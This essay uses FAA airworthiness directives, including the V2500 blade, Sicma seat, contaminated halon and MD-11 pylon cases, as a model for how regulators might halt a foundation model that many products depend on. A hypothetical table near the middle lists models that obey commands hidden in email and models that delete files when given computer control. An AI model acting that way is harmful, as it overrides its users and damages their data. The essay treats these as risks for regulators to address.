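# Component and engine airworthiness directives as a model for halting a foundation model used in many products

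## What a component airworthiness directive is and how an AI model resembles an engine

An airworthiness directive (AD) is a binding rule that an aviation regulator issues to correct an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine, propeller or piece of onboard equipment. Operators may use the affected item only as the directive allows. Some directives require only an inspection at the next oil change, while others ground an aircraft until a mechanic has replaced a part. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues them.

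Many airworthiness directives address one type of aircraft. "Component directive" is an unofficial but useful term for a directive that addresses an engine, an appliance or a shared part, and so applies to every aircraft carrying that item, regardless of who built or flies the aircraft. AI has a similar problem because many companies build their products on a few large models. A government order against one model (such as the order that forced the developer Anthropic to withdraw two of its models in June 2026) can therefore also stop products whose makers have done nothing wrong.

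### What the FAA has to find

The American rules are in eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. Under section 39.3, a directive can cover aircraft, aircraft engines, propellers and appliances. Under section 39.5, the FAA must make two findings before it issues a directive. The first is that a product is unsafe in some way, and the second is that others of the "same type design" probably share the problem or will come to share it. A type design is, roughly, the approved drawings, materials and processes that the maker uses to build every unit.

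Part 39 does not define "unsafe" or set a numerical threshold for it. Engineers make the first finding by judgement, and companies sometimes contest it, as a maintenance company did in the engine case described below.

The second finding separates a directive from an ordinary repair. A mechanic can fix one engine with a cracked blade, but to issue a directive the FAA needs grounds to expect the same crack in other engines. The cause doesn't have to be a design flaw. *Airworthiness Directives; Rolls-Royce Deutschland Ltd & Co KG Engines* (2025), an FAA directive on the Trent 1000 engine, concerns a maintenance problem. Mechanics may have "dressed" fan blades (smoothed out damage by removing metal) in places where the blade wall was thin and already under high stress. The FAA still determined that the condition was likely in other products of the same type design. The phrase "same type design"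 therefore seems to indicate which products may share a danger more than what caused it.

Once a directive is in force, whoever operates the product must comply with it. An operator who has not met the requirements breaks the law again on every flight. Under section 39.15, the directive still applies if someone has altered or repaired the engine in the area it covers. The FAA may approve an operator's proposal to meet the directive in another way, known as an alternative method of compliance, if it gives an acceptable level of safety. The FAA may also permit the operator to fly the aircraft to a repair base, and some airlines hold standing permission for this flight.

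Manufacturers share the work with the regulator. eCFR's *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* requires a company that holds a design approval to report an engine failure, a fire caused by an equipment fault or any of about a dozen other events within 24 hours of determining that it happened. If an investigation shows that a defect needs correcting in units already built, the manufacturer must send the FAA the data for a directive. An FAA review board then decides whether the condition is unsafe, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* page on responsibilities. Normally the agency publishes a proposal and takes public comments before it makes the rule final. When the danger is imminent, it can skip that step, and in the most urgent cases it sends registered owners and operators an emergency AD, which takes effect as soon as the agency issues it to them.

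### Why one engine flies on many makers' aircraft

An engine has a type certificate (the regulator's approval of a design) separate from the aircraft's. The engine maker first shows that the design meets part 33 of the aviation regulations, which sets the standards for engines alone. The engine then needs a second approval for each aircraft design that will use it. According to the FAA's *Installation Requirements for Aircraft Engines*, the office certifying the aircraft checks the installation against the rules for that class of aircraft, and the engine then becomes part of the aircraft's own certificate data. This suits an industry in which different companies make engines and airframes, because an engine maker can show once that a design meets part 33 and then sell the engine to several customers.

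Appliances follow a similar path. The eCFR defines an appliance as any instrument, equipment or accessory, including a radio, that is used to operate or control an aircraft in flight and is not part of the airframe, engine or propeller. Part 21 calls an appliance an "article" and reserves the word "product" for the other three. One common route to approval is a technical standard order, which sets a minimum performance standard for one kind of article. A company that meets the standard gets an authorization covering both design and production. The FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)* explains that this authorization does not cover installation, so someone must still show that the article suits a particular aircraft model.

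The FAA can also withdraw such an authorization, which ends the company's approval to manufacture the article, but the agency needs a directive to cover the units already flying. An order about an AI model must also distinguish between stopping a company from offering the model and stopping everyone else from using it.

The V2500, a jet engine from the consortium International Aero Engines, is used in several types of aircraft. The consortium's undated product page, *V2500 Engine*, lists three applications: the Airbus A320 family, the Boeing MD-90 and the Embraer KC-390, a military transport. About 190 airlines and leasing companies in some 70 countries operate the engine.

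### One directive, read closely

In August 2026 the FAA published a directive on this engine, *Airworthiness Directives; International Aero Engines AG Engines*. Rotor blades in the third stage of the high-pressure compressor, which squeezes air before combustion, had been failing, and this had led to engine fires, aborted takeoffs and in-flight shutdowns. The manufacturer traced the problem to blades with two part numbers, whose shrouds tended to wear until the blade broke.

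The paragraph on applicability covers ten engine models, if they contain a blade with either part number. It names no aircraft, so a reader has to learn from other sources which aircraft use these engines. Pratt & Whitney's *V2500* (2025) brochure confirms that model numbers ending in D5 belong to engines for the MD-90. The E5 version powers the Embraer transport, according to RTX, Pratt & Whitney's parent company. The directive would bind operators of any of these aircraft on the US register in the same way.

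In one sentence, the directive requires operators to replace the full set of blades with eligible parts at the next shop visit in which mechanics expose that rotor. It then defines an eligible part, exposure and a shop visit (United Airlines had asked for clearer wording about when the duty begins). After that, it gives the procedure for requesting an alternative method of compliance and the name, telephone number and email address of an FAA engineer.

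In the much longer explanatory text before the rule, the FAA estimates that 1,462 engines on US-registered aircraft are affected and that reworked blades would cost $30,085 an engine, or about $44 million in all. It also answers seven commenters. One of them, the maintenance company Lufthansa Technik, doubted that the condition justified a directive, arguing that newer blades break higher up and do less harm than older ones did. The FAA replied, without giving any probabilities, that a blade failure could still cause a fire, reduced control of the airplane or a shutdown in flight.

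This directive grounds no aircraft on the day it takes effect. The FAA expected no downtime because mechanics can do the work during scheduled maintenance. In its basic form, a directive sets a condition on continued use rather than acting as an off switch. It grounds aircraft when the condition is severe and the deadline is immediate.

A directive can also apply to a part much smaller than an engine. In March 2026, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Lycoming Engines* (2026) addressed connecting rod parts, which link the piston to the crankshaft in small-aircraft engines. The FAA identified the parts by nine part numbers and a range of shipping dates. The affected parts are used in more than forty engine series and models, and the agency estimated that the directive covered 45,152 engines on US-registered airplanes.

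### Models, and the products that depend on them

A foundation model is a large AI model trained for general use, on which people build other products. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper on regulating such models, cites GPT-4, which OpenAI used to build the chatbot ChatGPT. ChatGPT is a downstream product, meaning an application or service that depends on a foundation model made by someone else or by another part of the same company. The institute worries that building so many products on one model creates a single point of failure, with consequences across the whole network of products.

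Most chains are longer than that one. For example, Amazon also offers Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through its cloud service Bedrock. Suppose a software firm sells a hospital a program that drafts replies to patients' messages. The program sends each message to Bedrock, where Claude writes a draft. A doctor at the hospital corrects the draft and sends it, quite possibly without knowing that Anthropic or Amazon was involved.

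Claude in this example is a hosted model, meaning it runs on servers controlled by its developer or a cloud company, and users reach it over the internet. The company running a hosted model can switch it off at the server, and every product that calls it there loses it at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, which are the numbers set during training, and run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot switch off those copies. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, notes that misuse is harder to prevent and trace for open-weight models.

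The engine comparison therefore fits downloaded models better than hosted ones. Downloaded copies, like engines already installed on aircraft, are scattered among many owners, each of whom has to act. A hosted model is more like electricity from a central plant, because its operator can shut it off centrally.

| In aviation | In AI | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | Foundation model | Close in use, since one design serves many products. **Loose** on approval: the US has no type certificate for models |
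| Airframe | Downstream product | **Loose**: each engine installation needs approval, while a software firm can often connect a different model without asking anyone |
| Airline | Deploying company, such as the hospital | Close for open-weight models. **Loose** for hosted ones, where access ends whether or not the company acts |
| Regulator (the FAA) | Halting authority | **Loose**: the FAA acts under a standing rule with set findings, and a halting authority may have to improvise from other powers |

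AI models' lack of a certificate is probably the most serious of these gaps. When the FAA issues a directive, it is correcting a design that it or a foreign counterpart has already examined against published standards, and the approval holder has a duty to report failures. An authority that halts an AI model may be examining it closely for the first time.

The second finding in section 39.5 looks easier to make for AI, though. Products that call the same version of a model run the same trained parameters, so a fault that appears in one is very likely present in the others. It is less certain to cause harm there, because each product adds its own instructions and filters, and some firms train the model further on their own data. In aviation, section 39.15 keeps modified engines subject to the directive. If a modification interferes with the required work, section 39.17 requires the operator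 to request an alternative method of compliance. Unless the operator can show that the modification removed the danger, the request should propose specific actions to address it. A drafter could apply the same rules to modified models.

### Earlier comparisons, and proposals for recalls

Writers who compare AI oversight with aviation have mostly focused on certification before use. *Certified Safe* (2024) lays out an approval scheme for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The scheme draws mainly on the FAA's type certification, partly because new airplanes and frontier models are developed in broadly similar ways. A regulator would check the developer before training, to prevent theft or irresponsible use of the finished model, and again before release.

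*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) is more doubtful about applying aviation certification to AI. It argues that aviation's frameworks fail when engineers apply them to AI systems themselves, but that aviation's requirements for a complete document could still apply to the documents that govern AI. Five AI models scored a set of these documents, and by their scores none contained a "staleness trigger", a condition that would mark the text as out of date. If the argument is right, it supports borrowing from directives, because a halt order is also a document, and its drafter can copy the form of a good directive without first settling whether anyone can certify a model.

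A limited search turned up no proposal that takes airworthiness directives, let alone component directives, as the pattern for halting an AI model.

Recalls of AI systems are a more familiar idea, and some have already happened. Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientists, three days after its launch in November 2022, when users found that it invented papers. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered ChatGPT to temporarily stop handling Italians' data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it after making changes. The order named the product, not the underlying model. The European Union's AI Act lets national authorities require companies to withdraw or recall an AI system that breaks its rules.

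The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended that regulators compel not only developers but also downstream deployers and hosting providers to restrict, suspend or retire a model if harmful impacts, misuse or security flaws arise. It drew on the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medicines and medical devices, and mentioned civil aviation as a benchmark for how much funding a regulator needs. It acknowledged a weakness in the medical model, since medical devices are not general-purpose and the agency largely assesses them in narrow contexts. To address this, it suggested new, exploratory ways of assessing risk, and perhaps more monitoring after release. It also recommended requiring approval for a foundation model before it goes on the market, because it saw this as the most obvious point at which risks can spread, and a further approval for applications in critical or high-risk areas.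 The FAA does something similar when it certifies an engine separately and then approves each installation.

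## Choosing whether to name the component or the products that contain it

Anyone drafting a directive about a faulty part must first decide whether to name the part or the products that contain it. The FAA, for example, could write a rule about a seat or about every airplane model known to carry that seat. The two rules might cover the same aircraft on the day they take effect, but if the seat were later found in another model, only the rule about the seat would cover it.

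FAA staff write directives from an internal manual, according to the agency's page *Airworthiness Directive (AD)*. The newest version of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual*, revision D, still appears to be a draft, since the copy on the agency's website has "Month DD, YYYY" as its date and "TBD" as its effective date. It would cancel revision C, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual* (2010), which is presumably still in force. Despite the similar numbering, Order 8040.1D, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives* (2025), is a separate document on the agency's policy, authority and responsibility for directives, and it is already active.

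### The forms a directive can take

The title of an appliance directive gives the design approval holder and the kind of part, as in the draft manual's example, "Thommen Aircraft Equipment AG, Digital Air Data Computers". The FAA used the same form in early 2026 for *Airworthiness Directives; Aerospace & Defense Oxygen Systems SaS* (2026), after reports that portable breathing equipment had delivered no oxygen once people put it on. Operators had to replace the affected units and could not install more of them.

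A company other than the aircraft's manufacturer can design a modification, which the FAA approves through a supplemental type certificate, or make a replacement part under a parts manufacturer approval. If either proves dangerous, however, drafters name the aircraft's manufacturer in the directive's title, not the company that made the modification or part. One example in the manual covers Embraer airplanes with a particular passenger window from another company, NORDAM. This is probably because a window is not one of the kinds of item part 39 covers, so the directive has to apply to the airplane. The FAA took a similar approach to the V2500's compressor blades, naming the engines that contain them.

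When one modification is used on many manufacturers' aircraft, the title may be only "Various Airplanes" or "Various Helicopters", and the rule includes a table of manufacturers and models. One such table in the manual runs from Aerostar to Sabreliner and covers those airplanes only if they have been modified under one of three numbered certificates.

The FAA can instead issue a separate directive for each manufacturer. The manual has no criterion for choosing between a table and separate directives. However, it notes that engineers typically fill in separate worksheets (the forms that start the process) when the required actions or deadlines vary among models, which makes review and compliance easier. The same reasoning would favor separate directives when each manufacturer's aircraft needs a different repair, though the FAA then has to keep several rules consistent.

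All these tables are closed lists, so a rule does not apply to any aircraft missing from its table. A closed list can be complete for a modification, because a supplemental type certificate approves the change for particular aircraft models, so the FAA knows where it may lawfully be installed. The FAA has no list of approved aircraft models for an appliance built to a technical standard order, because that authorization does not cover installation.

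Engine directives are open in this sense. Under the manual, drafters include every affected engine model, even if some of those engines may be on amateur-built aircraft, which have no type certificate. Drafters don't name those aircraft, but their owners must still comply because the aircraft have an affected engine.

### The Sicma seat and the words "not limited to"

The manual's sample wording for an appliance comes from a real rule, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Sicma Aero Seat (Formerly Farner); Cabin Attendant Seats* (2006). A child had caught its fingers in the folding mechanism under a flight attendant's seat. The FAA gave operators 90 days from the effective date, May 18, 2006, to fit two protective covers to each seat. The French aviation authority had issued a directive on the same subject more than seven years earlier, in January 1999.

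The FAA counted about 5,584 of these seats on 698 US-registered airplanes. Sicma supplied the covers free and the work took about three hours per airplane, so the total cost was $136,110, or $195 per airplane.

The directive applies to all part and serial numbers of two series of Sicma seats. Its applicability paragraph adds that the seats are "installed on, but not limited to," the Airbus A319, A320 and A321, but this list doesn't affect who must comply. If an airline had one of these seats on a Boeing 737, for example, it would have to fit the covers even though the text names no Boeing aircraft.

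The second sentence is meant to help people find the seats. The FAA's aircraft registry has no information about appliances, so the office that writes an appliance directive lists, when possible, the aircraft in which the appliance "might be installed". The rule works even if that list is incomplete.

If the agency had instead applied the rule to "Airbus A319, A320 and A321 airplanes equipped with" the seat, the airline with the Boeing could have left its seat as it was. The owner of any other type of airplane that later received the seat, in a refit or as a secondhand part, could have done the same. The rule would have covered one seat and not another identical one, although either could injure a child.

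To close that gap, the FAA has to issue a new rule. Under the manual, it must supersede a directive to expand its applicability, and it cannot apply the old compliance dates to the newly added aircraft. Drafters also need a further procedural step to change the number or type of items covered between the public proposal and the final rule, because the public had no chance to comment on the additions.

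The open wording also has drawbacks. The operator of an unlisted aircraft may never receive a notice, and may learn of the duty only by checking the label on the seat. The list of parts must also be exact, because the directive's scope depends on it. The FAA had to supersede another Sicma directive, on passenger seats "installed on, but not limited to" two ATR airplane models, because of one seat series that the directive had included. The Federal Register reprinted the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Siemens S.A.S. Smoke Detectors* (2017) in full because the first printing had omitted a number from the part-number column.

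A rule on the component also covers aircraft on which the danger hardly arises. An attendant seat on an airplane that never carries children still needs its covers, unless the operator persuades the FAA to accept an alternative. Complying costs only $195 an airplane, and nobody commented on the proposal. Grounding every airplane with the seat would have been a much larger burden. A broad rule is easier to justify when the action it requires is minor, which halting an AI model usually is not.

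### Is the danger in the part or in the installation?

The manual gives a test for choosing the target in an instruction about where to send paperwork. If the unsafe condition exists in the appliance itself, such as when the appliance causes a fire or directly injures someone on board, the FAA issues the directive against the appliance. If the unsafe condition results from installing the appliance on an aircraft, engine or propeller, the FAA issues the directive against that product, "not the appliance".

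The Sicma seat is an easy case because its hinge can trap a finger in any cabin. But a seat with a safe hinge might fold down across an emergency exit on one airplane model. The remedy would be to move the seat on that model. A directive against the seat would make operators of other models do unnecessary work, and might not require the right repair.

In practice, a directive may name the airplanes even when the defect appears to be in a part. The FAA issued one such directive for certain A320 and A321 models after the backrest of an attendant seat bent permanently during a test, so that the seat pan could not return to its full-up position. Investigators found that some of the seats' back frames had never received a heat treatment. The FAA may have named the airplanes because it was adopting the requirements of a European directive. It is also possible that the untreated frames went only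 to those models, in which case naming the part instead would have made no practical difference.

The test also leaves out dangers that depend on something beyond the aircraft, such as the 5G phone signals that can disturb radio altimeters.

Naming the appliance takes more coordination inside the agency. If an appliance can go on airliners, small airplanes and helicopters, the engineer must clear the worksheet with every affected certification branch, and the writer must do the same with the draft. These branches know things about the aircraft that a specialist in seats or oxygen equipment may not. An authority that halts an AI model would need similar advice from the regulators of hospitals, banks and other users, but may have no standing arrangement for getting it.

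Aircraft owners in Europe may have to obey a directive that an American agency issued about an American part. According to *Airworthiness Directive*, an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, this rule covers engines, parts and appliances imported from outside the European Union. If the country responsible for an item's design issues a directive, it applies to EU-registered aircraft carrying that item, unless the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decides otherwise before the directive takes effect.

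### The MD-11 order and its extension six days later

On November 4, 2025, a UPS MD-11F cargo plane crashed after taking off from Louisville, Air Cargo News reported. Its left engine had come off during takeoff, along with the pylon that attaches it to the wing.

On November 8, the FAA issued an emergency AD that grounded the MD-11 and MD-11F until operators had inspected each airplane and made any necessary repairs using an FAA-approved method. On November 14, the agency replaced it with a second emergency AD, later published as *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025). The second AD kept the same requirements and added nine models from the related MD-10 and DC-10 families, because their engine pylons are similar in design to the MD-11's. The investigation was still open, and the FAA did not yet know why the pylon had failed.

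The agency estimated that the extended order affected 167 US-registered airplanes. The extension added few of them. The fleet tracker ch-aviation counted seven DC-10s in active use in the United States and eleven DC-10s and MD-10s in storage. No parcel carrier operated any of the seven active airplanes; four flew for 10 Tanker Air Carrier, two for Omega Air and one for Orbis.

These directives named aircraft types, even though the FAA suspected one particular structure, because a pylon is part of the airframe and not a separate product under part 39. An open clause like the one in the Sicma directive would also have worked badly here. An airline can read a model number off a seat, but it cannot easily decide whether its pylon is "similar in design" to one that failed, so FAA engineers had to compare the designs and publish a list of models. An open clause therefore suits exact copies of a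 part, but when similar designs can share the danger, someone has to list the affected models and keep the list up to date.

Starting with a narrow list meant that, for six days, operators could legally fly DC-10s that the FAA later judged to have the same unsafe condition. But if the agency had compared all the designs first, the MD-11s could have kept flying in the meantime. When the danger is urgent, it seems better to name the clearest case at once and widen the order within days.

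### Applying the test to an AI model

With AI, a directive could name the foundation model or the products built on it. Some dangers come from the model itself, whichever product it is in. For example, a model might be able to give working instructions for making a pathogen, and users might be able to get past most products' filters to obtain them. Other dangers depend on what a product allows the model to do. Suppose a software firm connects a model to its customers' bank accounts and lets it send money without anyone's approval. The same model may be harmless in a program that summarizes documents.

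Investigators can often separate these cases by swapping parts, which is far easier with software than with aircraft. They can run the model without the product's instructions and tools, and then inside other products. They can also run the product with a different model. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| What the swaps show | What the order should name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger follows this model into other products, and other models lack it | The model | Working instructions for making a pathogen |
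| The danger stays in the product whichever model runs it | The product | Payments sent with no human check |
| The danger needs this model together with a certain tool or permission | The model, but only in products that grant the permission | A model that deletes files when it has control of a computer |
| The danger appears with most models in many products | Probably no single model or product | Models that obey commands hidden in an email |

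An order against one model would do little in the last case, because customers would move to another model with the same weakness. A general rule on how products may handle email would help more.

The case that needs both a model and a permission is likely to be common, because more and more products let a model take actions on a user's behalf. The FAA's wording for modified aircraft names the aircraft models and then limits the rule to those with a particular modification. A halt order could likewise name a model and limit the halt to products that let it run commands without a person's approval, so the document summarizer could keep running.

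An order limited to certain permissions would be harder to enforce than its aviation equivalent. Changing an airplane takes parts and labor and usually leaves a record; the Sicma directive required a placard on each seat showing that the work had been done. A software firm can withdraw a permission and restore it the same day. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can also connect it to whatever tools they like, so the order would depend on the good faith of many people. If the danger is severe, that is a reason to name the whole model, although such an order could not retrieve the copies either.

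An order that names the model could borrow the Sicma wording almost directly. It would identify the model and version, then list the known products through which companies offer it, with the words "but not limited to" before the list. A closed list would miss internal tools that outsiders never see and products launched after the order. It would probably also miss products that reach the model through a cloud service, like the program that drafts a hospital's replies to patients. The open wording would cover all of these products even if they weren't listed, although tracing them is a separate problem.

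Related models are more like the DC-10. A developer may release several versions that share most of their training, and other companies may train a copy further on their own data. An order that covered "similar" models would leave each company to judge its own case, and most would probably judge in their own favor. The authority would do better to test the related models itself and add them by name, as the FAA did with the DC-10 within a week. It could do this before it understood the cause, if it had a specific reason to expect the same danger.

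### What European and proposed American laws would let an authority name

The European Union's AI Act provides separate powers over models and products. Article 93 allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the Act's term for a foundation model, to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any resulting commitments binding. The article uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

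Article 79 covers AI systems, such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants. National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, act first. An authority evaluates a system if it has sufficient reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority gives the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company does not act adequately, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system in its own country, and other countries follow unless one of them or the Commission objects.

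An amending regulation published on July 24, 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) changed who supervises some of these products. The AI Office, part of the Commission, now has exclusive competence over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). It also supervises AI systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines. These powers have applied since August 2 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*).

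CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions for AI systems that fall under certain EU product legislation, some high-risk systems, and systems used in law enforcement, border management, financial institutions and the administration of justice.

When OpenAI builds ChatGPT on its own model, the AI Office can generally examine the model and the product together and decide which to act on. If another firm builds a similar chatbot on the same model, a national authority normally supervises the chatbot while the Commission supervises the model, even though the engineering may be identical. The FAA chooses its target based on where the danger comes from, whereas the amended EU rules divide supervision partly by who made the product.

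This could cause trouble when a fault in a model is first found in an outside firm's product. The national authority can remove that product from the market, but the fault would remain in every other product that uses the model until the Commission acted. The opposite problem arises if fifty firms in ten countries all give a model the same dangerous permission. The Commission's power over the model is then too broad, and the national authorities would have to deal with the products separately. Still, the EU has a power at each level, so an official who identifies the right target can find someone with the authority to act on it.

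Judging by Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), the main proposals in the US Congress target the model. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, none of which is law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would target the developer as well, by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

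If the final texts give the new regulator no narrower power, it would struggle to deal with the program that sends payments unchecked. It could block the model, which would also stop the harmless document summarizer, or it could leave the program to whichever agency already oversees payments. The FAA rarely faces this choice, because its engineers can find out where the danger is and then target either the aircraft or the appliance.

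## Finding every installed copy

Once the FAA has chosen a part for a directive, it mostly leaves operators to find every aircraft that carries it. The agency publishes a description precise enough for each operator to search its own fleet. This works well when the part has a number and the records are accurate, but it worked less well for fire extinguishers that a supplier had filled with contaminated gas and for engine parts that a broker sold with forged certificates.

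### How operators search for a part

A part number identifies a design, and a serial number identifies one unit of it. If only some units are faulty, a directive can specify a range of serial numbers. If the part is still in production, the FAA's draft manual tells engineers to ask the manufacturer when the faulty run will end, so that the range also covers units not yet built.

The search often starts with maintenance records. If the required work depends on whether an aircraft has a particular part number, the FAA lets the operator review those records instead of having a mechanic inspect the aircraft, as long as the records positively identify the part.

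The same part may also be sitting in a storeroom, so many directives ban its future installation. One directive from the FAA (2025), for example, banned installing or reconnecting a certain unit or its wiring harness on any airplane, and gave a part number for each. Under the draft manual, staff may not skip a directive just because the manufacturer promises that every aircraft already complies, since an operator could later undo the modification. They also may not remove a directive just because no affected aircraft is on the US register, presumably since one could arrive from abroad.

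The FAA doesn't automatically learn what all these searches find, but it can require operators to report inspection results when it needs that information to decide whether to do more. Reports are due within 10 days under an emergency AD or a rule the agency adopted without prior comment, and within 30 days under any other directive. An engineer who wants reports sooner has to give a reason beyond an urgent need for the information. The manual suggests considering requiring reports when a fault comes from poor quality control, because they help the agency learn how widespread the problem is.

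Some directives don't require reporting. When the FAA adopted a European directive on certain Airbus parts in 2026, Delta pointed out that the manufacturer's instructions called for collecting part and serial numbers, although the proposed rule didn't require anyone to report them.

Staff have 24 hours after an emergency AD is signed to publish it, notify subscribers and foreign authorities, and mail it to registered owners. If the agency can't identify the affected appliance model, it may have to send the directive to all or much of the fleet.

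### Contaminated fire extinguishers, 2009 and 2010

Halon 1211 is a gas used in handheld fire extinguishers in aircraft cabins. In mid-2009 a whistleblower revealed that a British company, LyonTech Engineering, had been delivering contaminated halon, according to *Halon Contamination/Replacement*, a presentation by two EASA officials (Chittenden and Deletain, 2010). The European and British regulators identified 17 of the company's customers and approached the aviation firms among them one by one. The officials were initially concerned that the contaminated gas had gone into tens of thousands of handheld and lavatory extinguishers.

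An extinguisher with contaminated halon has the same part number as one with clean halon, so investigators had to trace the gas. One supply tank fills about 300 extinguishers. EASA analyzed the contents of extinguishers returned from service and worked out which batches were suspect. It then issued directives listing serial numbers where the halon was less than 90% pure or had no test result.

The lists kept growing. Deletain (2010), in *Status on HALON contamination*, gives the sequence:

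- An emergency directive in November 2009 covered 483 extinguishers made by Fire Fighting Enterprises.
- A December directive covered 2,317 units from the same maker, and a revision in January added one more serial number.
- In March 2010 EASA replaced a directive on another maker's extinguishers, partly to add 39 serial numbers.

By October 2010 the agency had issued eight directives covering roughly 8,200 handheld units.

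The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Fire Fighting Enterprises Limited Portable Halon 1211 Fire Extinguishers* (2010) required operators to replace every portable halon extinguisher from that maker unless someone "conclusively determined" that the most recent fill was acceptable. This meant that the gas came from a supplier other than LyonTech, or that Fire Fighting Enterprises had confirmed it met the specification. Stored units needed the same proof before anyone could install them. The directive lists 20 aircraft manufacturers but is "not limited to" them.

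This puts the burden of proof on the operator, which seems reasonable when a regulator doesn't trust its own list and replacement is cheap. In a later directive on helicopters, *Airworthiness Directives; L'Hotellier Portable Halon 1211 Fire Extinguishers* (2011), the FAA put the cost at $212 for the extinguisher and about an hour of work.

That helicopter directive also shows that a regulator can have a good list of serial numbers and still know little about where the parts are. It lists about 900 extinguishers, but the FAA estimated that it would affect about 1,000 helicopters, so some of those helicopters can't have had a listed extinguisher. The FAA apparently had to guess which helicopters carried the suspect extinguishers, even though it had their serial numbers.

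EASA never found every extinguisher with substandard gas, and it may not have needed to. FAA tests found no firefighting or toxicity problems with contamination of up to 25%. Chittenden and Deletain tentatively concluded that no more directives were necessary and that the remaining units could stay in service until they reached their age limit. They used three curves to forecast how many would remain each year, because the number depended on what counted as out of specification. They said the overall remaining risk was still under review. A year later, Deletain (2011) reported in *Halon Contamination* that several of the directives were still valid and that the agency had considered no directives necessary for engine fire-extinguishing systems.

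Someone had also falsified documents. Deletain concluded in 2010 that paperwork alone could not guarantee the quality of halon, and EASA planned guidance on how companies should test the gas when it arrived.

### AOG Technics, 2023

AOG Technics was a small British broker that mostly sold parts for the CFM56, an engine used on many Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. Its owner, Jose Zamora, forged the certificates that are supposed to show where a part came from and that an approved inspector has checked it. The sentencing judge, Picken (2026), found in *R v Jose Zamora Sentencing Remarks* that the company sold 60,234 parts with false certificates to 50 customers between January 2019 and July 2023, for about £6.9 million.

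This came to light by chance. In the first half of 2023, the maintenance division of the Portuguese airline TAP was discussing the correct configuration of certain dampers with the engine's maker, CFM International, a joint venture of Safran and GE. TAP mentioned that it had also received some new ones from AOG with a Safran certificate. Safran looked at the details and replied that the person who had supposedly signed the certificate didn't work there.

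TAP then sent Safran a list of everything it had bought from AOG, and Safran confirmed that the certificates for those purchases were forged too. By July 19, TAP had traced AOG parts to 52 engines that it maintained, some of which belonged to other airlines. On August 4, EASA and the British regulator published notices asking owners, operators, maintenance companies and distributors to check their records for parts obtained from AOG, "either directly or indirectly". The notices asked anyone who found such a part to check with the organization named on the certificate that it had issued the document.

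These were notices, not airworthiness directives. Aviation rules already prohibited putting unapproved parts into service, so companies mainly needed the seller's name.

The words "or indirectly" mattered for American Airlines, which had never bought from AOG. Some of its suppliers had, and the airline found 28 affected engines. FlightGlobal reported in October 2023 that CFM had checked 587 of its outside suppliers and found four instances of AOG parts entering its facilities. By then CFM had identified 126 affected engines and expected the total might change. Most of the parts were items such as bolts, washers and seals, which have no serial numbers.

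The best list of buyers was in AOG's files. The British regulator asked for information about particular parts, and AOG's lawyers supplied some of it. In September, CFM, Safran, GE and others got a High Court order requiring AOG to hand over details of all its sales of parts for two engine families, including the buyers, the certificates and the true sources.

Zamora said he believed the parts were airworthy, but Picken found that, without genuine documents, it was impossible to know whether they were new or could have passed an inspection. The known losses of £39.3 million are incomplete because they come from companies that account for 47,407 of the 65,014 parts AOG sold.

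An industry coalition formed to keep unapproved parts out of the supply chain has since made 13 recommendations, and its members had begun to carry out the short-term ones by September 2025, according to GE Aerospace's *Aviation Coalition Report Shows Progress Implementing Recommendations to Prevent Unapproved Parts* (2025).

### How a directive crosses borders

In international aviation rules, the "state of design" is the country whose authority is responsible for a product's design. When that authority finds an unsafe condition and a remedy, Annex 8 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation requires it to send the information to every member state that has an affected product on its register.

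The receiving state must also assess the information and take appropriate action. A foreign directive isn't automatically binding in the United States. FAA's *Airworthiness Directive Process for Mandatory Continuing Airworthiness Information* (2006), an order to the agency's staff, still requires an engineer to make both findings in part 39. The engineer starts by assuming that the foreign authority is right about the danger, and doesn't need to know the root cause. The order set a target of finishing 70 percent of these cases within 45 working days, by signing a proposal, an immediate rule or a decision that no directive was necessary.

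The FAA's pace in following the European halon directives varied widely. It published its rule on Fire Fighting Enterprises three weeks after the second European directive, but its rule on the helicopter extinguishers came almost 16 months after the European one. The FAA also allowed more time to comply than EASA in one case and less in the other.

The FAA notifies other countries in a similar way. It warns foreign authorities when it is about to issue an emergency AD, and it sends directives to countries that have told it they have an American-made aircraft on their register.

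Only mandatory information has this protection. *State of Design Responsibilities on Mandatory Continuing Airworthiness Information (MCAI)* (2022), Brazil's working paper for an ICAO assembly, notes that operators get other publications, such as ordinary service bulletins, on commercial terms. Some countries make those bulletins compulsory anyway, so their operators may depend on documents that the state of design has no duty to supply.

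AI has no real counterpart to this system. No treaty makes one country responsible for a model's design or requires it to warn the countries where people use the model. If an American agency found a dangerous fault in an American model, Brazil's government might learn of it from the news. The EU comes closest, because its AI Act has national authorities share findings about dangerous AI systems, but only within the EU.

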